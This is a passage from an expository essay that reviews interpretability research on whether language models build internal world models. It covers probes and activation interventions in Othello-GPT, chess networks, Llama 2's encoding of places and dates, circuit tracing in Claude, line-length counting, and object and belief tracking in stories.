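*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) compared base models with versions that had gone through this training. The trained versions solved more problems on a single try, but with many tries the base models caught up and often overtook them. This suggests that the training mostly made the models more likely to choose good solutions that the base models could already find occasionally. *ProRL* (2025), from Nvidia, found that much longer training could produce solutions to some problems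 that the base model never solved, however many tries it had. Whether training gives a model new abilities may therefore depend on how long the training lasts. Both studies used models far smaller than today's best.

*From Word to World* gives evidence that training on rewards builds on something learned through prediction. Some agents learned to predict the results of actions before they trained on examples and rewards. They ended up more successful than agents that skipped the prediction stage, with a gain of 15 percent in the science laboratory. If rewards alone built all the necessary structure, the prediction stage should have made little difference.

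Pleiss and colleagues compared GPT-5's chess moves at two levels of reasoning effort. This is indirect evidence, because the same trained network produced both sets of answers. They measured how much each move worsened the player's position, in hundredths of a pawn, and counted an illegal move as 1,000. More reasoning cut the average loss from about 51 to 12 in common positions and from about 846 to 299 in random ones. The loss in random positions therefore rose from 16 to 25 times the loss in common ones, and they suggest that written reasoning mainly amplifies memorised knowledge. But the ratio grew because the loss in common positions, already small, became tiny. In absolute terms, reasoning helped far more in the random positions, where memorised games are least useful.

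GPT-5 wrote about 3,400 tokens on average for a common position and 17,000 for a random one. In that much text, a model can write down where the pieces are, try a move and correct itself. Some of its representation of the board may then be in its notes instead of its activations. Researchers who want to know what a network learns internally from prediction alone can avoid this problem by studying networks that were trained only on lists of moves and have no room for notes.

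## Whether a network trained only on moves represents the board

The written record of a board game is a simple kind of text, and it is more useful here than ordinary writing because the rules determine the exact position after every move. Researchers can therefore compare the true position with what they find in a network's activations. The network itself receives only the moves.

*Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) proposed chess for this purpose. Its networks read each move as a starting square and a destination, such as "e2" followed by "e4". If the list stops after a starting square, the destinations to which the network assigns high probability indicate which piece it represents as being there. The networks appeared to track the board, but this evidence came only from their output. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, looked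 inside a network trained on a simpler game, Othello. The equation for the car's position in the city comes from a definition of a world model that three of them later wrote.

### Othello as a text

Othello players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board, which starts with four discs in the centre. A new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and all the trapped discs then flip to that colour. One move can therefore change squares on the far side of the board, and a disc may change colour many times.

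The record of an Othello game is a list of squares, such as "E3, D3, C5". It is easy to tell from the list which squares are occupied, because discs never leave the board. But whether a move is legal also depends on the colours of the discs, which are much harder to work out because you have to follow every flip from the start.

The researchers trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games in which a program chose each move at random from the legal ones. The network had eight layers, 512 activations per position and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square that is empty at the start. The input did not specify that the tokens were squares on a grid, or which squares were neighbours.

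Because the moves were random, knowing strategy couldn't help the network predict them, but knowing which moves were legal could. Suppose 40 squares are empty and eight of them are legal moves. A network that gave every empty square the same probability would have a loss of ln 40, or 3.69 nats. Spreading the probability evenly over only the legal moves would reduce the loss to ln 8, or 2.08 nats.

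After training, the network's most probable move was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time in games outside its training data, compared with 93.29 percent before training. To test whether the network had memorised its training games, the researchers trained another one without any games that begin with C5, one of Othello's four possible opening moves. The new network's error rate was only 0.02 percent, although none of the test sequences were in its training data.

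Stored sequences therefore can't explain the result, but local rules still could. A network trained on games with the other three openings can learn how a new disc affects nearby squares, and those rules work just as well after C5.

### Reading the board

The researchers trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Linear probes did badly, with error rates above 20 percent at every layer, though always answering "empty" would have been wrong 47 percent of the time. But some information about the moves survives even a random computation, and linear probes on a network with random weights had error rates of only 27 to 29 percent, so training seemed to have added little.

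The researchers then tried nonlinear probes, each a small neural network with one hidden layer. The probes' error rate fell from 11.3 percent after the first layer of Othello-GPT to 1.7 percent after the seventh. On the random network, it stayed near 26 percent.

Another version of Othello-GPT, trained on a much smaller collection of championship games, chose illegal moves 5.17 percent of the time, and the best nonlinear probes misclassified 9.4 percent of the board's squares. The version trained on more games predicted moves better, and probes also recovered the board from it more accurately, as the argument from accurate prediction implies. This supports the argument only weakly, because the two networks were trained on very different games.

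### Flipping a disc inside the network

A probe might be able to read the board from the network's activations even if the board has no effect on the moves the network predicts. To test this, Li and colleagues took 1,000 positions and chose one disc to flip in each, for instance from white to black. They adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe classified that disc as black, without changing the list of moves given to the network. In an example they show, changing a single layer wasn't enough because the next layer restored the original colour, so they repeated the change in every layer from the fourth to the last.

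They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. If eight moves were legal, they took the network's eight most probable moves and counted one error for each illegal move included and one for each legal move left out, so each wrong move counted as two errors.

When the researchers left the activations alone, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors per position, judged against the altered board. After the intervention, the average was 0.12. On another 1,000 altered boards, which no legal game could reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

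The impossible boards are the more informative test. No training game contained such a position, so the network couldn't have matched it to one from training. The later layers must have computed the legal moves at least largely from the colours of the squares, even when those colours contradicted the list of moves.

### The objection to strong probes

A powerful enough probe can compute the board itself. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Neel Nanda gives the extreme example of a probe that is a large network, which extracts the list of moves from the activations and replays the game. This probe would recover the board perfectly from a network that had only stored the moves. Melanie Mitchell was unimpressed by the first Othello result for this reason. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, she explains that the activations might be only a compressed copy of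 the moves, which a strong nonlinear probe could learn to turn into a board.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) had already suggested checking for this problem by also training the probe on a made-up task that only the probe itself could learn. A probe that does well on the real task and badly on the made-up one is more likely to be reading something from the network.

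The random network served a similar purpose for Othello. The same kind of probe misread about 26 percent of squares when applied to it, so the probe couldn't compute the board from what that network preserves. But this only partly answers the objection, because training might have put the moves in a form that a probe could use more easily, without producing a representation of the board.

The interventions are a stronger reply, since the network's own later layers responded to the change. Nanda considered them very strong evidence that the probe had found something real, but the method still made him uneasy. Many small adjustments guided by a powerful probe can push activations far from those that occur in normal use. He expected that anyone who really understood the network's representation could read and change it with much simpler tools.

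### "Mine" and "yours"

Nanda found that linear probes worked after all if he labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player whose turn it was. Othello-GPT predicts the moves of both players, and its activations record the discs in these terms.

For example, suppose Black opens a game with E3 and White replies with D3, which flips the disc on D4 but not the one on E3. Suppose also that a weighted sum of the activations is +1 when the disc on E3 belongs to the player to move and −1 when it belongs to the opponent.

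| Last move | Next to move | Colour of the disc on E3 | Relative label | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black plays E3 | White | Black | Yours | −1 |
| White plays D3 | Black | Black | Mine | +1 |

The disc stays black, but the sum changes sign. A white disc would give +1 and then −1. Over many turns, +1 therefore occurs about as often for black discs as for white ones, so a linear probe can't use the sum to tell them apart. Information about whose turn it is doesn't help either, because the probe would have to multiply it by the sum, and a linear probe can only add. A nonlinear probe can combine the two, and the earlier probes had probably learned to do this.

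The relative labels also suit the task because they let the network use the same rule on every turn. A move is legal if a line from the empty square runs over "your" discs and ends at one of "mine", whichever colour is moving.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, measured the difference. Linear probes for black and white classified at most 75.0 percent of squares correctly, while those for "mine" and "yours" reached 99.6 percent. Changing the board became much simpler too. To turn one of the opponent's discs into one of the player's own, the researchers added a multiple of a single fixed direction d to the activations x:

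new x = x + αd

where α sets the size of the change. This reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, about as well as the original method. They could also erase a disc, which reduced the errors from 2.73 to 0.02.

This answers most of the objection, since a weighted sum can't simulate a game of Othello. Nanda's result made Mitchell rethink her position, and it impressed her more after she and some collaborators tried to disprove it and failed.

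A linear probe might still benefit from facts that are obvious from the list of moves. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested this with a classifier that used who had placed each disc and when, but not the flips. It was right about 80 percent of the time. The linear probe for black and white was right only 74 percent of the time, so its score is not evidence of anything beyond the placement of the discs. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" scored 99 percent and accounted for 92 percent of the accuracy that placement did not explain. Garg notes that a classifier that also guessed some of the flips would leave less to explain.

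### When a readable board does nothing

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu, 2023) confirmed that the relative labels work and also tested smaller networks. A single-layer network predicted legal moves about 95 percent of the time. A linear probe could read much of the board from its activations, but changing the board in those activations did not change the predicted moves as it should have. A four-layer network did use the board information in its activations. The single-layer result shows that even a simple, accurate probe isn't enough to establish an encoded state.

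The same researchers found that changes to the last two of the network's eight layers had almost no effect on its moves, although probes could read the board from those layers almost perfectly. Apparently, the network no longer used the board information at that point.

Othello-GPT doesn't always seem to need the full board either. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer at which the whole board was readable with the earliest layer at which all the legal moves were. From about the middle of the game, the legal moves were sometimes readable before the board was, and this became more common towards the end. As the board fills up, an empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so a simpler rule may be enough. Changing the network's encoded board late in the game still changed its predictions, with errors falling from 1.99 to 0.11. The network may therefore use both a board and shortcuts,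 which the definition of an encoded state allows.

### Chess

Random Othello games are unlike anything people write, but researchers had gotten poor results from networks trained on human games. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) suspected that those networks had been trained on too few games. He trained two networks on 16 million human chess games, one character at a time. The larger network, with 16 layers, made legal moves 99.8 percent of the time. In a sample of 100 of its games, each differed from every training game by the tenth turn.

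A chess square can be empty or hold one of six kinds of piece in either colour, which makes 13 possible states. Linear probes on the trained network identified the correct state 99.6 percent of the time, compared with about 75 percent on networks with random weights.

To test whether the network used this board, Karvonen found a piece it was about to move and deleted that piece from the activations. The list of moves still implied that the piece was there. Before the intervention, only about 41 percent of the network's moves were legal on a board without that piece, mostly because the network moved it. With the intervention, 92 percent were legal. Deleting one pawn also made the probe read the other pawns less clearly. This kind of damage may explain some of the 8 percent of moves that were still illegal.

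The larger network also contained information about the players' skill. A linear probe could tell strong players from weak ones with 90.5 percent accuracy, compared with about 70 percent in a random network. The move lists contain no labels for skill, but knowing it helps to predict the next move. Karvonen then added a "high skill" direction to the activations and had the network play a weak version of the chess program Stockfish from positions reached by 20 random moves. The network's win rate rose from 16.7 to 43.2 percent. One explanation is that without the added direction, the network treated the random positions as evidence of weak players and predicted weak moves. This would resemble janus's simulator, which gives foolish answers when the conversation includes a foolish speaker.

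Balogh and Jelasity (2026) came to a less favourable conclusion in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*. They trained 24 chess networks using six collections of games and four training methods, and had opponents try to provoke illegal moves. They found that in most networks, the board read by a linear probe had no causal role in predicting the next move.

One opponent always chose the legal move that made the probe's reading of the board as wrong as possible. If a network relied on that board, this strategy should have been effective at provoking illegal moves. But in all 12 networks trained on random games, it provoked them less often than choosing legal moves at random did. Against a network trained by ordinary next-token prediction on 10 million games, the strategy succeeded 54 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for random moves.

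The two chess studies may disagree partly because they probed different layers. Balogh and Jelasity probed the last layer, while Karvonen's probes were most accurate at layer 6 of an 8-layer network and layer 12 of a 16-layer network. If chess networks resemble Othello-GPT, a board representation found in the last layer is no longer in use, and probing an earlier layer might have given a different result. Still, Balogh and Jelasity's study is a good reason not to assume that every network that plays legal chess relies on the board a probe can read.

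### Other networks, same game

Most of the Othello results come from one small network. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on the game, from GPT-2 to Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. When trained on the full set of random games, each model chose an illegal next move less than 0.1 percent of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, their error rates rose to about 3 to 6 percent. Pretraining on ordinary text gave no consistent advantage and often made the models slower to learn.

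Yuan and Søgaard wanted evidence that didn't depend on probes. They gave two models the same games and looked for a linear map from one model's activations to the other's. When they found the map by matching the same positions in both models, the mapped activations were 74 to 93 percent similar for models trained on random games. They regard this as stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes.

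That conclusion seems too strong. The models compared were trained on only 20,000 games and still chose illegal moves between 24 and 38 percent of the time on the random games, so they are very unlikely to have represented the board accurately. Similar activations might instead reflect information that is easy to get from the list of moves, such as how far the game has progressed or which squares are occupied. The legal-move results show that many kinds of network can learn the game, but the similarity scores don't show that they learn it by representing the board.

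*MetaOthello* (2026) is a more direct replication. It trained networks on Othello and on variants with different rules. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" worked in every network, including those trained on two games at once, where they were somewhat less accurate.

### The world or the statistics?

A sceptic could accept all of this and say that the network has only learned the statistics it needs for prediction. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) examines what that would mean, in a setting much like the city of wandering drivers. A walker starts at the centre of a grid and takes 20 steps. In the simplest version, the walk must end where it started, and every route that does so is equally likely. If the walker is x blocks east and y blocks north of the start, with r steps left, then

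P(next step is east) = ¼ × (1 − (x + y)/r) × (1 − (x − y)/r)

For example, a walker who is two blocks east of the start after six steps goes east with probability 0.18 and west with probability 0.33. The bias towards the start depends on both the distance and the time left.

The researchers trained small transformers to predict the next step and compared their activations with the walker's position and time, and with the odds of the next step. They found both, at different stages of the network. The first stage averages the steps so far. After "east, east, north", the average is two thirds of a block east and one third north, which gives the position when multiplied by the number of steps. Later stages turn this average into the odds of the next step. Networks trained on different versions of the walk had very similar activations after the first stage and much less similar ones later.

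In one version, obstacles at three different places left only north and south open, each equally likely. A network that represented only the odds of the next step could have treated those places as the same. The transformers distinguished them, as Shai and colleagues' transformers did with belief states that gave the same odds for the next bit.

The researchers also trained recurrent networks, which predicted moves just as well. Probes could read the position from these networks, but the networks mixed it with other information and had no separate stage for it. How cleanly a network represents the position therefore depends on its design as well as on the data.

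The grid can't show whether networks tend to represent the world rather than the statistics, because an ideal predictor needs exactly the walker's position and the time left to predict the rest of the walk. The same is largely true of Othello, where the board and the player to move determine every legal continuation. In these cases a compact version of the statistics is the board, so "it only learned the statistics" is not an alternative to "it represents the board". The statistics could differ from the world if some fact about the world never affected the text, or if the text were systematically wrong about it, as with the goldfish.

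The evidence that Othello-GPT encodes the board is about as strong as this kind of evidence can be. A simple probe can read the board from the network's activations, and changing the encoded board changes the network's moves as predicted, even when the new board is impossible. This contradicts the strong sceptical claim that next-token prediction yields only associations between tokens. Both results also hold for Karvonen's chess networks, though less cleanly, but only the first has been shown for most of Balogh and Jelasity's networks. A network can encode the board and still compute it through many local rules, as later work suggests Othello-GPT does.

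Training on Othello also puts unusually strong pressure on a network to track the state. In the position with 40 empty squares, knowing the legal moves lowered the loss on a single token by 1.61 nats, and nearly every token in the training data allows a reduction of this kind. In ordinary text, few tokens depend on any one situation, such as the position in a chess game, so tracking it exactly lowers a language model's loss much less.

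## What has been found inside models trained on ordinary text

To find out whether the results from board games carry over to large language models, researchers have looked inside the models for facts with known answers, such as where a city is, how long a line of text is, or which box contains a peach.

### Places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, searched for a map of the world inside Meta's Llama 2 models. They ran 39,585 place names separately through each model and recorded the activations at each name's last token. They then trained a linear probe to predict latitude and longitude from these activations, and tested it on held-out names. They did the same for places in the United States and New York City, and for three kinds of dates. The models were base models, trained only to predict the next token, so the information the probes found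 must have come from that training.

| What the probe had to predict | Names | R², 7 billion weights | R², 70 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of places worldwide | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.911 |
| Location of places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.864 |
| Location of places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.359 |
| Year of death of historical figures | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.835 |
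| Release date of songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.885 |
| Date of news headlines | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.746 |

An R² of 1 would be perfect, and a probe that always gave the average would score about 0. The scores were lowest for New York City, where many of the places are obscure. Writers mention the Caspian Sea far more often than the Borden Avenue Bridge, so we would expect this unevenness if having a world model is a matter of degree.

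More powerful, nonlinear probes did hardly any better than linear ones, so the information was already in a simple form. Asking the model for the location before giving the name made little difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores.

Gurnee and Tegmark also worried that the probe might have learned the map itself instead of reading it from the model. If the activations recorded only which country a place is in, a probe could still score very well by learning from its training examples where each country is and putting every place at the centre of its country. The researchers therefore trained probes without any places from one country and tested them on that country. For each place, they counted the share of all places that the probe put closer to the true location than it put the place itself. Guessing would give 0.5. For the largest model, the figure was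 0.07 when the probe had seen other places in the country and 0.16 when it had not. The probes tended to put the unseen country in the right direction from the others but in the wrong position, which the researchers call weak evidence that the model represents space.

Gurnee and Tegmark also tested whether a model uses the information it encodes about dates. In the smallest model, they found a single unit whose activity followed the release dates of songs, films and books. They gave the model a title and its creator, followed by "was written in 19", and held the unit at different values. In this small test, changing the value changed the decade the model predicted for a song, a film and a book. They claim to have found only "basic ingredients" of a world model, since a list of coordinates doesn't describe how anything changes.

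### How much of the map is in the words

People mention nearby places together and describe them in similar terms. A system that recorded only which words appear near each other might therefore place cities roughly on a map.

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested this on the places and historical figures from Gurnee and Tegmark's study. He used word vectors, an older technique that represents each word as a list of 300 numbers based on the words that appear near it. He averaged the vectors of the words in each name, without running the name through any network, and trained the same kind of probe on the averages. The probe reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death, compared with 0.87 and 0.78 for the smallest Llama 2 model.

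Most of Llama 2's advantage came from putting places in the right country. A predictor that always gave the average position of the places in the right country would score about 0.96. Within countries, the correlation between predicted and true latitude was low, though clearly higher for Llama 2 (0.35) than for one common set of word vectors (0.06).

Part of the network's advantage may also come from identifying which place or person a name refers to. Barenholtz tried vectors that represent a particular Wikipedia article instead of the words in its title. They matched Llama 2 on year of death and reached 0.79 on coordinates, but their typical error was about 2,450 kilometres, against 760 for Llama 2. When he left a continent out of the probe's training, the probe could not locate it from either kind of vector or from the network.

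However, one of Barenholtz's results suggests that Llama 2 contains some information about where places are within a country. He removed from its activations everything that a place's country could predict, then trained a new probe on the rest. The probe still ordered places within countries, with a correlation of 0.55 for latitude. The correlation fell only to 0.46 when he also removed what the activations shared with the word vectors. Barenholtz argues that a successful probe isn't enough to settle whether a language model has a world model, and the comparison with word vectors supports him. He doesn't claim that language models lack world models.

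Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain mathematically why counts of neighbouring words produce maps. They assume that how often two words i and j appear together depends on their separate frequencies and on the distance between the things they name:

P(i, j) = P(i) × P(j) × C(distance)

For months, the distance is the number of months between them. If C is 3 for a gap of one month, "March" and "April" appear together three times as often as their separate frequencies would suggest. For simple word vectors, the researchers prove that this pattern is enough to arrange the months in a circle. If t is the number of the month, from 1 to 12, its two largest coordinates are

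a × cos(2πt / 12) and a × sin(2πt / 12)

where a sets the size of the circle. The remaining coordinates are smaller waves that repeat more often during the year. Historical years form an open curve instead, and a probe can read a date or location from a weighted sum of such waves. The researchers found similar shapes in the activations of large language models.

The months still formed a circle after the researchers deleted the counts from sentences that mention two months. Thousands of other words, such as "ski" and "hurricane", also carry a little information about the time of year.

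The map still reflects real geography, because these word patterns depend on where places are and when things happen, much as the statistics of Othello games reflect the board. But the proof shows that a rough map takes very little to produce, and that finding one is weak evidence that a network can reason about places. The theory also covers only fixed word vectors. A language model's activations depend on context, and the researchers observed the arrangement of the months becoming more circular from layer to layer when the text made clear that "May" meant the month. To find out what a network does with such information, researchers have to follow its computation.

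### From Dallas to Austin

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, released in October 2024, correctly completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do so in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin, or it could have stored a direct association between "Dallas", "capital" and "Austin".

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude using a method called circuit tracing. A single unit in a language model usually responds to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a more readable substitute for part of the network. The substitute has 30 million units called features, many of which respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas. For a given prompt, the researchers calculated how strongly each active feature affected the others and the output, then graphed the strongest connections. Because the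 graph describes the substitute rather than Claude, they treated it as a hypothesis and tested it by changing the corresponding activations in Claude.

The graph contained the two steps. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". To test the middle step, the researchers used a prompt about Oakland to find the features that represented California. They then suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento" even though the prompt still named Dallas, which a stored link from Dallas to Austin can't explain.

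The graph also contained direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so the model used this shortcut alongside the two-step route.

An internal step of this kind reduces how much a network has to store. Suppose people ask ten different questions about the states that contain 300 American cities. Storing each answer separately would take 3,000 links. Storing each city's state and ten facts about each of the 50 states would take 800, and any new fact about Texas would immediately apply to every city in it. The network is doing more than associating words, because it uses the intermediate fact to reach the answer. But it is following links between stored facts, and Texas does not change during the calculation, so this is different from working out how a situation develops.

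### A rhyme before the line

Lindsey and colleagues tested whether Claude chooses a rhyme only when it reaches the end of a line. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with a line about hunger that ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude wrote the second line.

When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". Intervening at any other token had no effect on the rhyme. The features also affected words before the rhyme, such as the "like" that introduced the comparison with a rabbit. In a random sample of 25 other poems, the researchers activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended the line with the chosen word 70 percent of the time.

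A network trained to predict one token at a time can therefore prepare for a word several tokens away. The smaller networks also computed things in advance for later tokens when their training allowed it. Representing two candidate words slightly resembles trying out alternatives before acting, as Kenneth Craik described. However, the features represent words that may appear later in the text, not events in the world, and the experiment doesn't show that the model works out what would follow from each choice.

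These cases are not a representative sample of Claude's behaviour, because Lindsey and colleagues chose them from the roughly one quarter of prompts that gave them satisfying insight. They found planned rhymes in only about half of the poems they examined, perhaps because the substitute model missed some or because Claude doesn't always plan. Even a successful graph covers a small part of the computation, and it doesn't explain why Claude draws on some earlier tokens rather than others. The changed answers are stronger evidence than the graphs, because the researchers observed them in Claude itself.

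### Counting the characters in a line

The study of line breaks that Scott Alexander cited gives a much fuller account of one calculation. Old emails, source code and court rulings often have lines of limited width, so a model that predicts such text has to detect when a line is full. People can see this on the page, but a language model receives only a list of tokens, which doesn't directly give the number of characters in each.

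*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a line width of 50 characters. The current line has 42 characters, leaving room for eight more. With the space before it, "tin" needs four characters and fits. "Aluminum" needs nine, so the model should start a new line. Claude 3.5 Haiku adapted to every width the researchers tested, from 15 to 150 characters, usually by the third line.

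After the second layer, a linear probe could read the current count with an R² of 0.985. The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 form a curve that winds mostly through six dimensions. This shape keeps neighbouring counts far enough apart to distinguish, without the enormous activations that the largest counts would need on a straight line.

A similar curve records the width of earlier lines. Attention heads, the parts of a transformer that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one, compare the two. One head rotates the curves so that each count lines up with a width slightly larger than itself, which makes the head respond when the line is nearly full, whatever the width. Other heads respond at different distances from the end, and together they give a precise estimate of the remaining space. The network then combines this estimate with the length of the word it is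 about to write. In effect, it predicts a line break if

characters needed > characters remaining

The researchers tested the count by changing it. If μ(c) is the average activation at count c, they replaced the activations x with

new x = x − μ(42) + μ(c)

As they changed c, the predicted probability of a line break changed, although the text stayed the same. When they removed the part of the activations that held the count, the loss rose sharply where the next token was a line break and hardly at all elsewhere. They also found strings of characters that disrupted the count, which they compare to visual illusions.

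The objection about word associations doesn't apply here, because no word is associated with the forty-second character of a line. The network has to calculate the count again for every line. This count is among the clearest encoded states that researchers have found in a large language model, and it contradicts the sceptical prediction that probes will find only associations between words. But it describes the layout of the page, so it doesn't show that the network tracks the people or objects in the text. Line breaks are also common enough in training text that counting characters improves the network's predictions.

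*The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* describes how a small transformer learns the task. Early in training, removing the part of the activations associated with the count made no difference. Removing it began to matter as the curve formed, which was also when the transformer started predicting line breaks accurately.

### Objects in boxes

To follow a story, a model must track changes in the situation it describes. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models* (2026) reports that some models with fewer than a billion weights can track objects in stories, and that sufficiently large ones do so more accurately than people. The tests included invented words and unlikely objects, so familiar associations would help little. Training models to follow instructions improved their tracking on explicit tests but not on implicit ones, which suggests that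 pretraining had already produced the underlying ability.

In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked inside models as they read short texts about seven boxes. A text might begin with an apple in Box 0 and a peach in Box 1, then describe someone putting a watch into Box 1 and moving the apple there. It ends with "Box 1 contains the", and the model has to complete the sentence.

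A model might update a record of all the boxes after every sentence. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) calls a similar hypothesis a "global state update" and compares it to mental simulation in people. If a model did this, a probe should be able to read the contents of every box at the end of the text, whichever box the question was about.

Probes of CodeLlama, a model with 13 billion weights, could not reliably identify which box held each mentioned object. They were right less than 30 percent of the time, compared with about 12 percent for guessing. Probes for whether an object was in the box named in the question were right nearly 90 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The network apparently collects the relevant information from the earlier text only after the question shows which box matters. It also doesn't work through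 the changes to the boxes' contents in order from layer to layer.

Linear probes can miss information that a network stores in a more complicated form, so their failure doesn't prove that the network has no full record. But the way the models handled removals also suggests that there isn't one. When someone in a text removes an object, the network attaches a kind of tag that makes it less likely to name that object in its answer. The tag applies to the object in general instead of to one box, so removing an apple from Box 1 could also make the network less likely to name a different apple in Box 3. Tang and colleagues used this mechanism to predict several kinds of mistake, found them in the models' answers, and partly corrected them by cancelling the tag.

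Othello-GPT, by contrast, encodes the whole board, but the list of moves it reads never states the colours of the discs. The box texts name every object and every box, so a transformer can look back at the text to answer correctly about any box. It does not have to represent the whole room or simulate how the situation changes in its activations.

A more elaborate decoder can give the opposite impression. Liu (2026), in *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations*, recovered the locations of objects in 1,200 simple stories with up to 99.6 percent accuracy. The decoder first estimated where each person was and what they were holding, then used a fixed rule to locate the objects. If Mary has the milk and walks to the kitchen, for instance, the rule can put the milk in the kitchen. The language model supplied information about the people and what they held, but the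 high score doesn't show that the model itself applied the rule. Liu also warns that a decoder's built-in assumptions affect what such experiments find.

### What a character believes

Stories also require readers to distinguish what is true from what a character believes. In a standard psychological test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. A child who understands that beliefs can be false says Sally will look in the basket. Language models can pass this test, but they may have memorized this well-known story.

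Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, wrote new stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink, sometimes without seeing what the other does. They gave the stories to three open models, the largest with 405 billion weights, and asked them what a character believed a container held. They found that the models record the order in which characters, containers and drinks appear, and store these records with the drinks. To answer the question, a model first finds the position of the right drink in that order, such as "second drink", and then looks back to get its name.

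To test this in a Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights, researchers copied activations from one story into another at the token just before the answer. In one example, the original story mentions beer and then coffee, and the correct answer is "coffee". The copied activations come from a second story, where the correct answer is "tea", the first drink mentioned. Copying activations from the last layers changed the model's answer to "tea" in all 80 cases of this kind, as it should if those layers already contain the name of the drink. Copying them from the middle layers consistently changed the answer to "beer", which is wrong for both stories but is the first drink in the original. The middle layers therefore carried the position of the answer rather than its name.

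This method is systematic, and a memorised story can't explain it. It resembles looking up an entry in an index more than imagining a scene. If one character in a story is described as able to watch another, the model also records who can see whom and uses that record to retrieve what the observer would have learned.

Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, tested whether any of this machinery is used only for reasoning about minds. They compared stories about false beliefs with stories about photographs that no longer match the scene, and with Python code in which a copied list keeps its old value after the original changes. All three tasks require noticing that a record is out of date. In Qwen2.5, an open model with 14 billion weights, they found a group of attention heads that detected the outdated record in all three tasks.

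They then measured how the output of 22 of these heads changed when a record was out of date, and added that change while the model answered questions about beliefs. Compared with a random change of the same size, the change taken from beliefs moved the answer by 20.9 logits, the one from photographs by 23.2 and the one from code by 15.6. Logits are the scores from which a model calculates its probabilities, and each extra logit multiplies the odds of one answer over another by about 2.7. The transfer was weaker in the other direction. When the task was code, changes taken from beliefs and photographs had less than 40 percent of the effect of the change taken from code itself.

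The network thus has a general way to represent that a record differs from the present situation, and it uses this for beliefs. The researchers leave open whether it also has machinery specific to minds. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) similarly finds that the machinery for simple beliefs also handles beliefs about other people's beliefs. Reusing a mechanism requires less machinery than having a separate rule for each kind of story, and it is closer to a general principle.

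It is also fragile. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which probes could separately read the true situation and a character's belief. The representation of the true situation was fairly stable, but small, irrelevant changes in wording disturbed the representation of the belief. Sahin and colleagues cite a test built by searching for difficult combinations of people entering, leaving, talking and moving objects. On those stories, GPT-4o was right 9 percent of the time and a Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion weights was never right. Prakash and colleagues analysed only stories that the model had answered correctly. The mechanism they found explains how a model can succeed, and newer models may use it more reliably, but we can't learn from those stories how often it fails.

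## Whether the internal picture is one coherent model or many local rules

A network can encode a board position or a street corner and still make inconsistent predictions. To test for a coherent model, researchers check whether the network makes the same predictions after different histories that lead to the same situation. Other researchers have studied how individual parts of a network compute the state and found large collections of local rules. A network built from such rules can still make coherent predictions.

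### Why legal next moves are not enough

Vafa and colleagues, whose 2024 tests use the definition of a coherent model, describe the world behind the text as a finite automaton. This is a finite list of states together with a rule that gives the next state for each allowed move. In the city of wandering drivers the states are corners, and an entry in the rule might be

next state(Station Corner, east) = Market Corner

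If no street leads east from a corner, "east" is not an allowed move there. Othello and chess also fit this description, with far more states.

A network *recovers* the automaton if, after every possible history, it accepts exactly the continuations the automaton allows. The researchers prove that exact next-token prediction guarantees this. A network that accepts exactly the right single moves after every history also accepts exactly the right continuations of any length, because each move in a continuation is a single move after a longer history.

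The guarantee disappears if the predictions are only nearly exact. Their example is a version of the game Connect-4 in which players drop discs into seven columns and continue until the board is full, whether or not anyone gets four in a row. A move is legal if its column still has room. Suppose each column holds 1,000 discs, and a "model" gives every column a probability of one seventh, whatever has happened so far. Each column can contain anything from 0 to 1,000 discs, so the share of positions in which no column is full is

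(1000 / 1001)⁷ ≈ 0.993

In more than 99 percent of positions, then, every move this model suggests is legal, although it encodes nothing about the board.

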